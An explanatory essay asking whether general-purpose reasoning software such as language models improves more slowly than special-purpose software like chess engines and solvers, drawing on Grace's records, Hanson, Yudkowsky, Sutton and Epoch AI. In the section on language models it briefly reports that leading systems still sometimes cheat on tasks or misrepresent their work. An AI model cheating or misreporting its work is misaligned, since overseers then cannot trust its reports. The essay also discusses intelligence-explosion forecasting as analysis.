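# Is Progress in General-Purpose Reasoning Software Harder to Speed Up than Progress in Special-Purpose Software?

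## What is being compared, and what "harder to speed up" means

Computer programs get better at a task when the machines that run them become more powerful or when programmers find better methods. For some kinds of program, such as chess engines, records of this progress go back decades. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) found that better methods had contributed roughly 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware in the areas she surveyed. Software that can reason about almost anything is too recent to have such a long record. People who forecast AI development therefore want to know whether the old records are a fair guide to the new software, or whether progress in general-purpose reasoning software is harder to speed up.

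### From chess engines to language models

Special-purpose software solves one defined class of problem. A chess engine, for example, can choose chess moves but can't plan a delivery route. General-purpose software can reason about many kinds of problem without being rebuilt for each one. The main example today is the large language model, a program that learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing and can then answer questions, write code or work through a proof. The economist Robin Hanson drew this contrast in *Is Software Generality Overrated?* (1997), just after a computer had beaten the best human chess player. He noted that the winner was a "relatively focused and non-general system" and wondered how long the drawbacks of generality would delay software with abilities as broad as a person's.

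Most programs fall somewhere between these two. One way to place them is by how much work a person has to do when the problem changes. Programmers write knowledge of chess into a traditional chess engine, and for a different game they would largely have to start again. A SAT solver is broader. It takes a logical formula, such as "A or B, but not both", and looks for a way to make it true. Engineers can use one solver for many kinds of problem, such as checking a circuit or planning a timetable, but they have to translate each problem into a formula themselves. An image classifier, which sorts photographs into categories, learns from labelled examples. The finished program handles only its own categories, but the training method works for almost any set of pictures. With a language model, the user describes the problem in ordinary words, and the model does most of the translating.

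So some of the software that forecasters call narrow is much broader than a chess engine. If breadth alone slowed improvement, SAT solvers should have improved somewhat more slowly than chess engines. Comparing their two records could not settle whether it does, because the fields differ in many other ways, including how many people work in them.

Language models are also an imperfect stand-in for general reasoning. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the best systems still sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging problems that experienced people can solve. Measuring the models' progress is another difficulty. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated the rate of progress from how well about 230 models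 predict the text of two standard collections, one of them drawn from Wikipedia. Predicting text is a well-defined task with an exact score, so in that respect it is more like chess than general reasoning, even though the models are general.

### Separating software from hardware

Hardware progress means more computation for the same money or time. Software progress means a better result from the same computation, or the same result from less. The gains from each multiply. Ho and colleagues cite a comparison of solvers for mixed-integer programs, which are optimisation problems where some quantities must be whole numbers. Over about two decades, better methods made the solvers 50 times faster and better machines made them 20 times faster, for a combined speedup of 1,000 times.

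Spending also affects how much computation language models use, because a company can buy more of the same chips without any hardware progress. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 for leading language models. Better hardware and higher spending both contributed to that growth.

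Data is harder to classify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists it as an input separate from compute and algorithms. But cleaner training text lets a model reach the same result with less computation, just as a better algorithm does, and a newsletter article from Epoch AI counts both as software progress. Its author suspects that better data may account for most of the gain, which would make the usual name, "algorithmic progress", somewhat misleading.

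Researchers often estimate software progress indirectly. Grace suggests taking the overall improvement and removing the approximate contribution of hardware. *The Price of Progress* (2025) applies the same idea to the cost of using language models. It includes only open models, to limit the effect of competition between sellers on prices, and then divides out the fall in hardware prices, which leaves a gain of about threefold a year. The weakness of this method is that any error in the hardware figure also produces an error in the software figure.

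### Compute efficiency gain and doubling time

A chess rating and a language model's test score have no common unit. Whether progress looks exponential or linear can also depend on the score chosen. As Grace points out, if programmers keep doubling the speed of a chess program, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially, while its Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength, rises linearly. One way around these problems is to compare how much compute different methods need to reach the same result. Ho and colleagues count a method as twice as good as another if it needs half the compute.

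The compute efficiency gain is the factor by which a new method reduces the computation needed to reach a given score. If an old method needs 10 billion operations and a new one needs 2 billion, the gain is 5. Multiplying the gain by the computation actually used gives the "effective compute", which is the amount the old method would have needed to do as well.

Doubling time expresses the rate of gain in months. It is the time in which the computation needed for a fixed result halves, so that efficiency doubles. If efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, then

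doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln *g*

A threefold gain per year is equivalent to doubling about every 7.6 months, since ln 2 / ln 3 ≈ 0.693 / 1.099 ≈ 0.631 years.

The conversion is useful because researchers publish in both forms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the halving of compute every 8 months from Ho and colleagues, a guess of fourfold a year by Dario Amodei (the head of the AI company Anthropic), and the threefold a year from *The Price of Progress*. The corresponding halving times are 8, 6 and about 7½ months, which agree closely. Differences in doubling time compound, though. Over six years, a doubling every 16 months multiplies efficiency by about 23, and a doubling every 8 months multiplies it by 512.

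A single doubling time also assumes that a new method saves the same factor at every scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) drop that assumption and write the gain as a function of compute, *f*(*C*). If the old method uses compute *C*, the new one matches its performance with *C*/*f*(*C*). One number fully describes the gain only if *f* is constant. When *f* rises with *C*, the improvement is scale-dependent, meaning that the same method saves little compute in a small experiment and a great deal in a large training run.

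### Three claims under one phrase

The simplest reading of "harder to speed up" is that general-purpose software improves more slowly. The most direct test is to compare doubling times for both kinds of software, ideally over the same years. A clearly longer doubling time for language models would support the claim, but so far theirs appears to be shorter. Ho and colleagues estimate that it is about 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14, while the estimates they collected from other fields of computing often correspond to a doubling every one to two years. However, doubling times don't measure how much work went into the improvement, and language models may have improved quickly because so many people were working on them.

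That possibility leads to the claim that adding researchers speeds up general-purpose software less than it speeds up special-purpose software. Two fields could both double their efficiency every year, one with the same ten people throughout and the other only by doubling its staff each year. The second field would get far less from each extra person. Testing the claim requires data on effort as well as efficiency, and effort is harder to measure. Grace notes that even when a chess program has a single author, it is unclear how many hours that person spent or how much they took from a wider community. Where researchers can estimate both effort and efficiency, they summarise the relation as the returns to research effort, *r*. Doubling the cumulative effort multiplies efficiency by 2 to the power *r*. A lower *r* for language models than for chess engines or solvers would be evidence for the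 claim.

In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of a talk with Carl Shulman, Anders Sandberg gave a reason to expect that extra effort would speed up AI progress only weakly. If AI depends on rare insights, and on experiments whose results researchers must wait for, then 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot beat 1,000 people working for ten. Special-purpose research also involves waiting for results, so his point supports a difference between the two kinds of software only if the waits are longer, or the insights rarer, in general-purpose research.

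The phrase can also mean that general-purpose software improves only when hardware grows too. "Hardware" here means all the computation developers can get, whether from better chips or more of them. This could happen because new methods help only in large training runs, or because researchers need large experiments to find out which methods work.

One can test how much a new method improves on an old one by running both at several amounts of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains that the gain in capability at a fixed compute budget is the same for small and large budgets if progress is independent of scale, but may grow substantially with the budget if progress depends on scale. Epoch AI's newsletter article gives an example from experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, who compared the LSTM, an older neural network design, with the transformer, the design behind today's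 language models. The transformer's efficiency gain was 6.3-fold at 10<sup>15</sup> operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>.

It would also help to see whether models kept improving while training compute didn't grow, but there have been few such periods. Compute and methods advanced together for most of the last decade. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a summary of the work by Ho and colleagues, gives this as one reason why the contributions of compute and methods are hard to separate. According to the newsletter article, capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute. This is evidence against the word "only", but not against a weaker dependence on compute.

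Gains in special-purpose software can also depend on scale. Ho and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 families of algorithms in which better algorithms mattered more as problems grew larger. Scale-dependence would therefore make progress in language models harder to speed up only if their gains depend on scale more than gains in special-purpose software do.

### Why forecasters ask

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently capable machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, in an "intelligence explosion". Grace collected her records with that possibility in mind. She reasoned that if algorithms reliably become twice as good in six months to five years, an intelligence explosion might take about that long. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) called the central unknown the returns on cognitive reinvestment,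 meaning how much further improvement an AI system gets by using its abilities to improve AI. He added that nobody understood well how hard a general AI would be to improve.

The question has since become more practical. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI systems wrote over 80 percent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent between March and August 2026. They argue that software matters most for what comes next because developers can use an improved model for research almost immediately, while new hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes the extreme case, in which AI systems improve AI software in a feedback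 loop and become dramatically more capable on existing hardware. This loop would start more slowly if general-purpose software improves slowly. It would gain little from millions of extra AI researchers if progress responds weakly to effort, and it would have to wait for new chips if software cannot advance without them.

Sandberg and Shulman argued that slow software progress could still lead to a sudden transition. If software is what holds AI back, hardware will keep improving in the meantime. When researchers find the missing ideas, there will be enough spare computing power to run many copies of the new system immediately.

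At least one prominent forecast has already got this comparison wrong. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers would have enough effective compute to train an AI that could transform society. To estimate software progress, she started with special-purpose software. The compute needed for a fixed result had halved about every 16 months for image classifiers, and solution times had halved about every 13 months for mixed-integer solvers. She then assumed slower progress for a general system, partly because researchers cannot aim at it as directly as they can at a clear benchmark. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, her forecast implied a gain of about 30 percent a year, while Epoch AI's later figure was 200 percent, a tripling each year. Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the model had a median date of 2043 for human-level AI. When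 John Crox put Epoch AI's figures for software and compute growth into it, the date moved to 2030. Cotra had warned that her adjustment for general systems left "massive room for judgment" and that software progress was the part of the model she had spent the least time on.

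## Arguments for and against expecting general-purpose software to improve more slowly

Cotra expected breadth to slow improvement in software, a possibility Hanson had raised in 1997. Most of the arguments on both sides are older than today's language models, which makes them easier to judge, because several led to predictions that have since come true or failed.

### What generality costs

Hanson argued that a program that can do many different tasks runs more slowly and takes longer to write, test and maintain. It also needs common sense, the huge stock of everyday knowledge that people use without noticing, and he thought that writing all of it down for computers would be daunting. He also suspected that the benefits of breadth are smaller than they look. People can learn a wide variety of things, yet many spend all day on one narrow task. If employers make so little use of their workers'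 breadth, they may not pay much extra for breadth in software.

Hanson therefore imagined a long period in which computers would take over routine, specific tasks while people kept the general reasoning. The boundary might move slowly, since people would also be getting better at general tasks, partly by using computers. He even thought we might learn to speed up and modify human brains before software caught up.

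The argument about common sense assumes that someone has to enter the knowledge piece by piece. The Cyc project tried this, and its staff built a database of about 25 million hand-written statements. Language models instead learn everyday knowledge from text that people had already written for other reasons, and they can now do far more than Cyc. But general-purpose software still runs more slowly. For example, choosing a chess move takes much more computation with a large language model than with a chess engine.

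But an overhead like that makes general software less efficient at every date without slowing its improvement. If a general program needs 100 times as much computation as a special-purpose one, and both double their efficiency every year, the ratio stays at 100. Testing is the overhead most likely to affect the rate of improvement. A change that helps a general program with one task may harm it at another, so developers have more to check before they keep the change. This would reduce the progress each researcher makes, but Hanson did not estimate by how much.

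### A mind with many modules

Hanson gave a more specific argument in an April 2016 conversation with Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker investigating risks from advanced AI. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson* (2016), he believed that the human brain has many modules with different structures and that a single mental task may use many of them. The more modules a system has, the less it gains overall when one of them improves.

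Suppose a program has ten modules that run one after another, and each takes a tenth of the running time. A programmer doubles the speed of one module. It now takes a twentieth of the original time, while the other nine still take nine tenths:

new running time = 0.9 + 0.1/2 = 0.95

Doubling the speed of a module that takes up 10 percent of a program's running time makes the program 1/0.95 ≈ 1.05 times as fast, a gain of about 5 percent. Even if the module took no time at all, the gain would be only about 11 percent. In a program with a single module, doubling the module's speed would double the program's speed.

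Accuracy behaves similarly. If a task has ten steps and a program gets each one right 90 percent of the time, it completes the whole task about 35 percent of the time (0.9<sup>10</sup>), assuming errors in different steps are independent. Improving one step to 95 percent accuracy raises this only to 37 percent.

A module that doesn't improve at all is a bigger problem. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with preventing suffering, Brian Tomasik quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who warned that when one part of a system can improve itself, other parts will start acting as bottlenecks. Suppose nine modules in the ten-module program double in speed every year and the tenth never changes. After five years the program is 7.8 times faster, compared with 32 times if all ten had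 improved, and it can never become more than ten times faster than it was at the start.

None of this shows how many improvements people will make in a year. If ten teams each double the speed of their own module every year, a ten-module program doubles in speed every year. A one-module program needs only one team to improve at the same rate.

The returns to research effort, *r*, need not be lower either. Suppose each module's efficiency is proportional to the effort spent on it raised to the power *r*, and developers divide a total effort *E* equally among the ten modules. The efficiency of each module, and so of the whole program, is then proportional to (*E*/10)<sup>*r*</sup>. Doubling *E* multiplies this by 2<sup>*r*</sup>, as it would for a program with one module. Under these assumptions, a program with many modules needs more effort to reach a given level of efficiency, but the same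 proportional increase in effort still produces the same proportional gain. The argument for slower improvement is stronger if some modules respond poorly to effort, because those will eventually take up most of the running time.

Hanson's argument also depends on general-purpose software having more separate parts than special-purpose software. But he counted ordinary software, along with economies and ecosystems, among the complex systems that improve through many small changes. He suggested using the past half-century of software development as the benchmark for AI unless someone has a specific reason to expect a difference. This supports applying the historical records to general systems without adjusting them downward. Hanson has pointed out elsewhere that algorithms and hardware improved at similar rates in those records. His target in 2016 was a "hard takeoff", where one AI system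 becomes vastly more capable within days or weeks. Steady progress at the pace of chess engines would have been compatible with his view.

### Improving something without a score

A programmer who changes a chess engine can have the old and new versions play thousands of games against each other and keep the change if the new one wins more often. Nobody can test general reasoning so simply, because developers have to decide what counts as better reasoning before they can tell whether a change helped.

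Tomasik drew a similar contrast when he discussed the Atari and Go programs built by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In Go, a program can see the whole board and consider every legal move, and precise rules determine what each move does. The real world is much harder to measure, and the choice of actions is almost unlimited. He calculated that even strings of letters shorter than 50 characters outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. Suppose a program has to give answers that a human judge finds funny. If it starts by printing random letters, the judge will almost never reward it, so it has almost nothing to learn from.

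In a November 2015 update, Tomasik predicted that people would have vastly more powerful software tools long before they had competent autonomous agents, because he thought software that could act on its own with common sense was far harder to build than tools for a single domain. Being harder to build doesn't imply slower improvement, since general software could start much further from its goal and still advance just as quickly. Tomasik didn't compare rates of improvement, and he doesn't mention Grace's records in the essay.

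His median estimate was that human-level AI was about 90 years away, and he said he would be surprised to see it in less than 50, although he urged modesty about all such forecasts. Those dates now look much too late, because little more than ten years after his update, AI systems were writing most of the code at one of the leading AI companies.

In a footnote about the joke-writing program, Tomasik considered giving it a dictionary and a simple statistical model of language so that it would produce mostly coherent sentences. He thought this would make a general problem narrow, because people would be supplying so much of the knowledge in advance. He missed that a sufficiently good language model would itself be general. Developers trained such models to predict text, a task with an exact score, and getting better at prediction also improved many of their other abilities.

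The score is still a substitute for what developers want, since a model can get better at predicting text without becoming more honest. Developers therefore also train models on problems with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics questions and programming exercises. This works less well for abilities such as deciding which research question is worth pursuing, where it may take years to learn whether a choice was good. The lack of a score for such abilities is a good reason to expect slower progress on them. It is also a reason to expect extra researchers to help less, since they would have trouble telling which of their ideas had worked.

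### A few deep insights

Yudkowsky disagreed with the idea that a broad mind needs many separately designed parts. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he described intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", meaning the ability to find good solutions in many areas without wasting computation. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. People also play chess and write programs with brains that evolved for neither. If the same mental methods underlie these skills, improving those methods should improve all of them. In the ten-step task above, raising the accuracy of every step from 90 to 95 percent would increase the completion rate from 35 to 60 percent.

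Yudkowsky found some evidence in human evolution that general minds did not seem to become drastically harder to improve as they advanced. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and Yudkowsky thought that most of the difference between the two species came from better algorithms. He admitted that this evidence is hard to quantify. It also leaves open whether evolution would have improved a narrow ability any faster.

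Yudkowsky and Hanson had been arguing about this since 2008, in blog posts and later in person. Yudkowsky guessed that about ten insights separated the AI of the time from superhuman AI, and that perhaps only one or two were really important. Hanson expected most useful tools to need thousands of small insights from a large community. Hanson, who had worked as an AI researcher for nine years, wrote in a passage quoted by Tomasik that he had never seen one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another.

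Evidence from the brain gives some support to each side. Tomasik notes that blind people can use the visual part of the cortex to process sound, which suggests that one learning method can handle very different inputs. But other brain structures, such as the amygdala, which processes fear, seem to have specialised jobs. A method for learning to recognise things might therefore not be enough for everything else a mind does.

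Open Philanthropy staff suggested how both sides could be partly right. They thought it possible that a few more advances as significant as deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, would be enough for human-level AI. These advances would probably help by letting an AI quickly learn how to improve in many areas, rather than by improving each area directly. The finished system could be very complicated even if simple methods produced it. Language models fit this description fairly well, because a compact training method sets billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. This weakens the module argument considerably, since a system can have many specialised parts without researchers having to improve them one at a time.

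Yudkowsky's example was DeepMind's Atari system, a single program that learned dozens of video games from the pixels on the screen, without help from experts on the individual games. Tomasik replied that hardly anyone had tried to build strong specialised programs for most of those games. He also pointed out that DeepMind's program scored below human level on *Ms. Pac-Man*, which Microsoft researchers beat in 2017 by concentrating on that game. DeepMind's program scored zero percent on *Montezuma's Revenge* until later work added a form of curiosity that encouraged it to explore. One insight had helped with many games, but the hardest ones still needed extra work.

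Yudkowsky's position also contains a tension. Important insights that apply everywhere may be very rare, and Sandberg and Shulman thought that extra researchers could do little to make rare insights come sooner. General software might then improve rapidly on average, in occasional large jumps, while responding only weakly to additional effort.

Yudkowsky also doubted that old records could settle the question. He argued that comparison with past cases works poorly when the new case differs more from the old ones than they differ from each other. A chess engine and a scheduling program probably have more in common than either has with a general mind. If so, their history is weak evidence for either slow or fast progress in general-purpose software.

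### How the predictions turned out

Many of Hanson's and Yudkowsky's predictions can now be checked. Hanson's were slightly more accurate overall, although neither was very precise, and the result depends on how much weight each prediction gets.

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed most clearly about hardware. Yudkowsky expected algorithms to matter most, and he thought a mind about as smart as a human could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, perhaps even one from 1996. Hanson said that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to apply old methods with more computing power. The deep learning boom began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image classifier whose designers used graphics chips to train a much larger network than they otherwise could have. Over the next eight years, the computation used in the largest training runs doubled roughly every six months. Hanson's view was much closer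 to what happened, which is evidence that progress in general-purpose software depends on growth in hardware.

Hanson was also right that improvements would spread between AI systems. He predicted that designs would become more standardised, as they have in most technologies, while Yudkowsky expected designs to differ so much that an improvement to one system would be hard to transfer to another. Most leading systems now use the transformer, and a better transformer can help with speech, language and images. But if one change can improve so many abilities, those abilities are less separate than Hanson supposed, which weakens his module argument.

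Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. He thought it had almost no chance of working, while Hanson called its knowledge base "truly spectacular" and thought the approach was promising. By 2011 Hanson accepted that Cyc might have the wrong content or format.

But Hanson also argued more broadly that an AI would need much of the knowledge people have built up, and the evidence for this is mixed. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games, which Yudkowsky took as support for his view that a good design could do without such knowledge. Hanson replied that he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly that way. Language models, which are much more general, learn from a large share of everything people have written. So far, human knowledge seems to matter more for general-purpose software than for some special-purpose programs,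 so progress in general-purpose software could slow if developers run short of good text.

It is harder to say who was right about the number of insights. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through many small changes, which fits Hanson's view. But the transformer is a fairly simple idea with very wide effects. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of changes that help more as training compute grows. If so, Yudkowsky was right that a few ideas could produce most of the progress, but those ideas needed the hardware that Hanson had emphasised.

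### General methods and cheaper computation

The best-known argument for general methods also relies on hardware. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (in which programs learn by trial and error from rewards), looked back over 70 years of AI research. He concluded that general methods that make use of computation work best in the end, by a large margin.

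Sutton's explanation is that researchers usually work as if the computation available to them were fixed. In that case, one of the few ways to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem, and this often helps in the short term. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, computation becomes much cheaper. Methods that can use the extra computation keep improving and eventually overtake those that depend on human knowledge. Sutton singled out two such methods, learning and search (trying many possibilities).

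Sutton's second lesson was that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that researchers should stop trying to build them in and build only the methods that can discover this complexity. So he could accept Hanson's description of the mind as a set of modules and still reject the conclusion that people must improve it part by part.

In his essay, Sutton recommends search and learning over hand-written rules, whatever the program is for. These methods are general, but a program that uses them can still be special-purpose. A chess engine that uses search still only plays chess, and chess was one of Sutton's own examples. The essay therefore does not support the prediction that a program for every task will improve faster than a program for one.

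The lesson also depends on hardware, since Sutton's general methods win as the available computation grows. If computation stayed fixed, the hand-built program might keep its lead for a long time. His argument is therefore a good reply to anyone who expects general software to improve slowly while computers keep getting cheaper, but if anything it supports the claim that general software needs growth in hardware to improve.

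The lesson's scope is also uncertain. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepted that computation plus general methods "keeps winning" but asked what the limits of that rule are. DeepMind researchers restated the lesson cautiously in a 2022 paper quoted in the encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson*, writing that generic models have tended to overtake specialised ones "eventually". Sutton's argument includes no estimate of how long that takes, which someone forecasting the next five years would want to know.

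### One system instead of many

General-purpose software may also improve quickly because it attracts more money. Suppose ten companies each employ 100 researchers to improve a different program. An advance in the scheduling program doesn't help users of the translation program. If one general system can do all ten jobs, the same 1,000 researchers can work on it, and each advance may reach all the users.

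In the simple model of the ten-module program, greater investment could cancel out the disadvantage of having many parts. A general system with ten modules needs ten times as much effort as a program with one, but if it also attracts ten times as much investment, each module gets as much attention as a separate program would. Any improvement that helps several modules at once is then an added advantage.

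Pooled effort rarely works quite that well. Competing AI companies keep many of their methods secret, so several may pay for the same discovery. Tomasik also notes that engineering projects tend to get less from each worker as they add workers. He nevertheless suspected, without giving data, that AI research could go at least ten times faster with 10 to 50 times more funding. If a tenfold speedup took the full 50 times, each doubling of funding would make research about 1.5 times faster.

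Much of the money also goes into chips, so the effects of higher spending are easy to mistake for better software. A shift of investment from many programs to one can happen only once. While it lasts, the number of people working on general systems grows much faster than the number of researchers overall, so progress may be unusually rapid. This would count against the claim that general software improves slowly, but it wouldn't show that extra effort produces more progress there than in special-purpose software. Progress could slow considerably once most of the available money and people have moved to general systems.

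## Records of progress in six areas of software

Hanson wanted to use the history of ordinary software as the benchmark for AI. Grace's report was an early attempt to quantify that history. MIRI, a Berkeley research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, released it in August 2013 (MIRI 2013). Grace wanted to know how fast progress is, whether it comes smoothly or in jumps, whether it slows down, and how much of it comes from large insights rather than later tinkering. She called the report "a collection of first glances". She used sources she could find quickly, including competition results, chess rating lists, a software company's tests of its own products and emails from researchers.

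### Taking out the hardware

A few of Grace's records come from tests on fixed machines, so any improvement must be due to software. For the rest, she estimated the total improvement and subtracted what hardware had probably contributed. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) describes how this worked for chess and Go. Grace looked in the literature for how much a program improves when its computing power doubles. She then calculated how much improvement would have come from Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing power doubles every 18 months to two years, and credited the rest to software. If a team bought a much bigger machine than the trend implied, this method would wrongly credit the gain from the extra power to software.

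This is how she reached her main estimate that gains from software were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware. She also found that most improvements were incremental and formed a fairly smooth curve over periods of years. At 100 percent, software doubles a program's efficiency as often as hardware doubles its computing power, and at 50 percent it does so half as often. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes a similar conversion into doublings that Cotra got from the researcher Paul Christiano, who thought Grace's results were consistent with efficiency doubling every 13 to 36 months.

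The single range hides large differences between the areas. This table has seven rows because it lists chess and Go separately, while Grace counted them together as game playing.

| Area | Progress | Part due to hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Logic (SAT) solvers | 5–15% a year in competitions | Little, because the machines were similar |
| Mixed integer programming | Speed roughly doubled each year | None, because the hardware was the same |
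| Chess | About 50 Elo points a year | About half, with wide uncertainty |
| Go | About one stone a year | About half, with wide uncertainty |
| Physics simulations | Exponential growth in effective speed | About half |
| Factoring | About 5.5 more digits a year | Unclear |
| Machine learning | Shrinking gains in percentage accuracy | No estimate |

### Solvers

The best-controlled data are for SAT solvers, which look for a way to make a logical formula true. Organisers of the SAT competition run rival solvers on the same machines and publish every result. Grace used the contests of 2007, 2009 and 2011, which produced about 190,000 timings. She found 189 practical or handcrafted problems that appeared in two consecutive contests and compared the best times from each. On average, the later solvers needed 35 percent less time, a reduction of about 19 percent a year. For randomly generated problems,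 the yearly reduction was 12 percent at the quicker end of each batch and 29 percent at the slower end. The 19 and 29 percent figures exceed the 5 to 15 percent range in her summary, so the rate is uncertain even for SAT solvers.

If solvers need 19 percent less time each year, their speed doubles in a little over three years. If they need 10 percent less, the rough figure in Grace's conclusion, it doubles in about six and a half years. Hardware that doubles in power every 18 months improves much faster than either. Grace's range for software gains is 50 to 100 percent of hardware gains, so SAT progress is slightly below the range at 19 percent a year and far below it at 10 percent.

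SAT solvers also sped up more on harder problems. Among the practical and handcrafted problems, solvers became 24 percent faster a year on those that had taken over 100 seconds, compared with 9 percent on those that had taken less than a second. This is another small example of special-purpose software improving more on larger computations.

Mixed integer programming solvers improved much faster. They find the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many trucks to send to each warehouse. Grace's main evidence was a test of versions of the commercial solver CPLEX released between 1991 and 2007. The test used 1,852 problems from real applications, apparently on one machine. The software alone roughly doubled in speed each year, so it improved faster than hardware did.

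Hernandez and Brown point out that the chief executive of Gurobi, a company that sells solvers, designed the benchmark and analysed the results for a later version of this comparison, so he had a reason to show rapid progress. However, the test stopped the clock at 30,000 seconds. Many of the old solvers would have needed longer, so the limit makes them look better than they were and understates progress. Hernandez and Brown knew of no related area with faster measured progress over the same period.

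Progress in other planning software was less regular. For one type of linear programming, where quantities can be fractions, algorithms made the software 3,300 times faster and hardware made it 1,600 times faster in the years before 2004. The algorithms then improved little until 2011. For staff scheduling, Grace found 16 published algorithms and 48 test problems, but nobody had tried most of the combinations.

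### Chess and Go

Chess has the longest record. Programs gained about 50 Elo points a year between 1985 and 2007, and one estimate going back to 1960 is about 40. A later estimate, from Thompson, Ge and Manso's *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), is 37.6 points a year for 1957 to 2019. The overall rate is therefore fairly well established, but it is much harder to separate the contributions of software and hardware.

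One of Grace's sources estimated that a chess engine must run six times as fast to look one level deeper into the tree of possible moves. Experiments in the 1970s with an engine called BELLE suggested that each extra level added about 200 rating points, at least for engines rated below 2,000. Since a sixfold increase is about 2.6 doublings, each doubling of speed would add about 77 points. If speed doubles every 18 months, that comes to about 51 points a year, enough to account for all the progress without any improvement in software.

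Other estimates are much lower. Chess programmers on internet forums commonly estimate that doubling speed adds 60 points, which implies 40 points a year at the same pace of hardware improvement. When the Swedish Chess Computer Association upgraded its test machines in 2008, ratings rose by an average of 120 points. After allowing for the extra processors and a new operating system, Grace could attribute only about 0 to 30 points to the doubling of processor speed. This implies at most 20 points a year. Her conclusion that hardware supplied about half of all progress is a reasonable middle estimate, but her evidence is consistent with much larger or smaller shares.

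Grace had good reason to reject the idea that software contributed nothing. In 2013 the best engine on one rating list was rated 256 points higher than the best engine of 2006 with the same number of processors. Nearly all of this improvement came in a single jump in 2008, when a new version of the engine Rybka appeared. Progress in chess had been smooth for decades but was uneven in the last five years of her record.

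Thompson and colleagues reached a very different split. Differences in computing power explained 88 percent of the variation in performance, and a tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 Elo points. That left 12 percent for other causes, such as algorithmic improvements independent of computing power. But because algorithms and hardware improved together over those six decades, a statistical comparison that includes only computing power will attribute to it much of the improvement that came from algorithms. The 88 percent is therefore probably too high as an estimate of hardware's contribution, and it does not refute Grace's estimate of roughly half.

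Grace also looked for evidence that sharing ideas speeds up progress. Houdini's developer said that much of the engine's strength, which made it the top engine in 2013, came from techniques used in open-source engines. But Grace found no general jump in ratings that she could attribute to open-source development. Perhaps shared code mainly helped newcomers catch up with the leaders.

The evidence for Go is weaker. Grace measured progress in stones, the extra pieces a weaker player may place on the board before a game to even the chances. In one annual challenge against young human players, the record handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and later stayed the same for three years. Much of the other data came from an online server where programmers could use any hardware and tended to use bigger machines for important contests. Doubling the computation added roughly 100 Elo points,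 with smaller gains at higher levels. Grace's estimate that hardware accounted for about half of the progress depends on a loose comparison, because she had the effect of hardware in Elo and the total progress in stones.

### Physics, factoring and machine learning

Physics simulations calculate how a physical system, such as the hot gas in an experimental fusion reactor, changes over time. Grace's main source was a 2004 report that made the case for funding large simulations. According to a graph in the report, better methods had increased the effective speed of fusion simulations about as much as better hardware had. For simulations of magnetic materials, the report said that computers became 1,000 times faster between 1970 and 1995 and that algorithms added a further factor of ten million. People arguing for funding had good reason to pick impressive examples, as Grace noted, so this area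 adds little support to her general estimate.

Factoring means finding the prime numbers that multiply together to make a given number. The largest number factored with general methods grew from around 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 digits. But the computation used to set the records had risen about ten-thousand-fold since 1990, and each extra digit makes the task harder. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, Grace would have needed to know how many digits people could factor with a fixed amount of computation. Without that information, the factoring records neither support nor contradict the headline range.

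Machine learning programs learn to do a task from examples. Grace collected results for transcribing speech, translating, recognising objects in pictures, and parsing (working out the grammatical structure of a sentence). Reported accuracy in parsing rose from between 60 and 77 percent in 1989 to 90 percent in 1992, but had reached only 93.2 percent by 2008. The computer scientist Ernest Davis told a colleague of hers that progress often followed this pattern, in which a simple method does fairly well, moderate work improves it, and further gains then become very difficult. In two speech studies, each equal reduction in errors required multiplying the training data by the same factor.

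Grace also quoted a 2013 email from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, about the image classifier AlexNet, which had an error rate of about 15 percent when competing systems had about 25 percent. LeCun attributed the result to a well-established method, an efficient program for graphics chips and a large set of training pictures. Grace did not estimate how much of the progress in machine learning came from hardware, so this area does not support the range of 50 to 100 percent either.

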